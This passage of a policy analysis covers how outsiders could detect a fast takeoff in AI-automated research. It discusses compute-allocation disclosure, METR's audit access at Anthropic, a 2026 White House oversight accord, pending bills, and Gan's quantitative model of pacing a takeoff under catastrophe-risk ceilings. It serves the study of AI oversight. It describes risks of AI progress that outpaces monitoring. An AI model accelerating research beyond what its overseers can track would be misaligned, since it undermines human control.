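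Public benchmarks didn't provide an earlier warning. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own tests showed one. Either the independent tests missed a real change or Anthropic's tests made its models look better than they were, and outsiders had no way to tell which.

Staff surveys are quick but unreliable. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, May 2026) found that the company's survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answering such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up a lot before AI fully automated it.

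Monthly figures for compute allocation would help explain a measured speed-up. IFP asks companies to publish how they divide compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and paying customers, and how much goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by humans. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project also wants companies to publish their allocation or share it with outside assessors, but doubts they will do either voluntarily, since it isn't in their competitive interest.

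A company could report its compute allocation honestly and still mislead people. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside customer that uses a company's AI to generate training data and then sends the data back. The compute would count as serving customers, although it helped to train the next model. To catch this, auditors would need access much like employees have, and would probably also need to interview staff.

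The access METR had at Anthropic is a reasonable model, with some gaps. Lorica points out that METR couldn't freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published assessment, though METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. That right matters most for warning, because the public could hear that progress had sped up even if it couldn't check the evidence. But Anthropic agreed to all of this voluntarily, and outsiders need the same information about every leading developer.

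### What companies have to disclose

The main US arrangement for outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
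2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

It originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date too. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

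As reported, none of these commitments covers how a company divides its compute or how fast its research moves. An auditor might come across both, but the auditor's job is to check whether the safety controls work. The reported terms also include no promise that the public will see the results.

The federal government may also learn about advanced models through early access, which Trump asked companies to provide in a June 2026 executive order. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month is little use for detecting a takeoff, because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it. The details of the review are also secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, asked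 Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the order.

IFP finds that US federal and state laws require little public disclosure of how companies use compute or automate research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but require nothing specific to automated research. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers.

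Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate AI research. Such a report would come close to a warning that a takeoff is starting, but the company would have to recognize the event and report it honestly. According to IFP, neither bill would make companies disclose how they use their compute. IFP itself prefers industry norms to a legal mandate for that disclosure.

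Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some practices into law.

### How a lost hardware delay would affect pacing plans

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to slow it when it becomes dangerous. Such plans need time, and having to wait for hardware to be built would have provided some.

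Gan works through one such plan in detail. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises that no AI milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival country can't take the lead. In the scenario, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes the scenario's main judgments from the AI Futures Project and notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower.

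The developer's compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does, so it grows eightfold over the takeoff. Research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, and also rises as the AI becomes more capable. Because compute keeps arriving, 18 months of research achieve as much as about 32 months would with the compute available at onset:

(12 ÷ ln 2) × (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1) ≈ 31.7

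The 12 in the equation is the number of months the square root of compute takes to double. The equation also gives the length of the takeoff under other assumptions about hardware. The last column shows when the AI reaches the capability at which the risk first passes the ceiling in Gan's full-speed scenario.

| Compute after onset | Length of takeoff | AI reaches the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
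| Doesn't grow | 32 months | Month 20 |
| Doubles every nine months | 21 months | Month 15 |
| Doubles every six months, as Gan assumes | 18 months | Month 13 |
| Is eight times as large from the first day, then doesn't grow | 11 months | Month 7 |

METR's finding became public about 13 months after the faster progress began. If outsiders took that long to confirm a takeoff, a regulator would have seven months left in the top row and none in Gan's scenario. In the bottom row, the regulator would be about six months late.

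A shorter takeoff also leaves less time for safety research. Gan calculates that even with all its compute on safety, the developer would need at least 17.2 months of research to bring the final model's risk under the ceiling. The scenario allows 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay). The regulator therefore can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% (17.2 / 30) as productive as Gan assumes. An 11-month takeoff allows only 23 months, which raises the minimum productivity to about 74%, assuming the final model is equally dangerous in both cases.

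A temporary pause doesn't restore all the lost time, because companies keep installing chips while research is stopped. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months if the developer then resumes at full speed. If compute also stopped growing during the pause, the delay would be the full 12 months. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that compute companies leave unused during an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

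Plentiful compute can help if the regulator controls how the developer uses it. In one of Gan's plans, the developer does only safety research for the first year. It then follows its original research schedule a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half, because the total has quadrupled. The rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing until the takeoff ends. If safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the plan satisfies both promises, and the chance of catastrophe is at most 8%. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value of their AI services.

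The percentages depend on judgments that nobody has tested, and Gan says they aren't estimates. Gan also tries a 36-month takeoff, which lowers the minimum productivity for keeping both promises from 57% to 50%. But the plan depends on starting the safety year at the beginning of the takeoff and on checking what the developer's chips are doing. At the end of 2026, no US rule required companies to disclose what their chips were doing.
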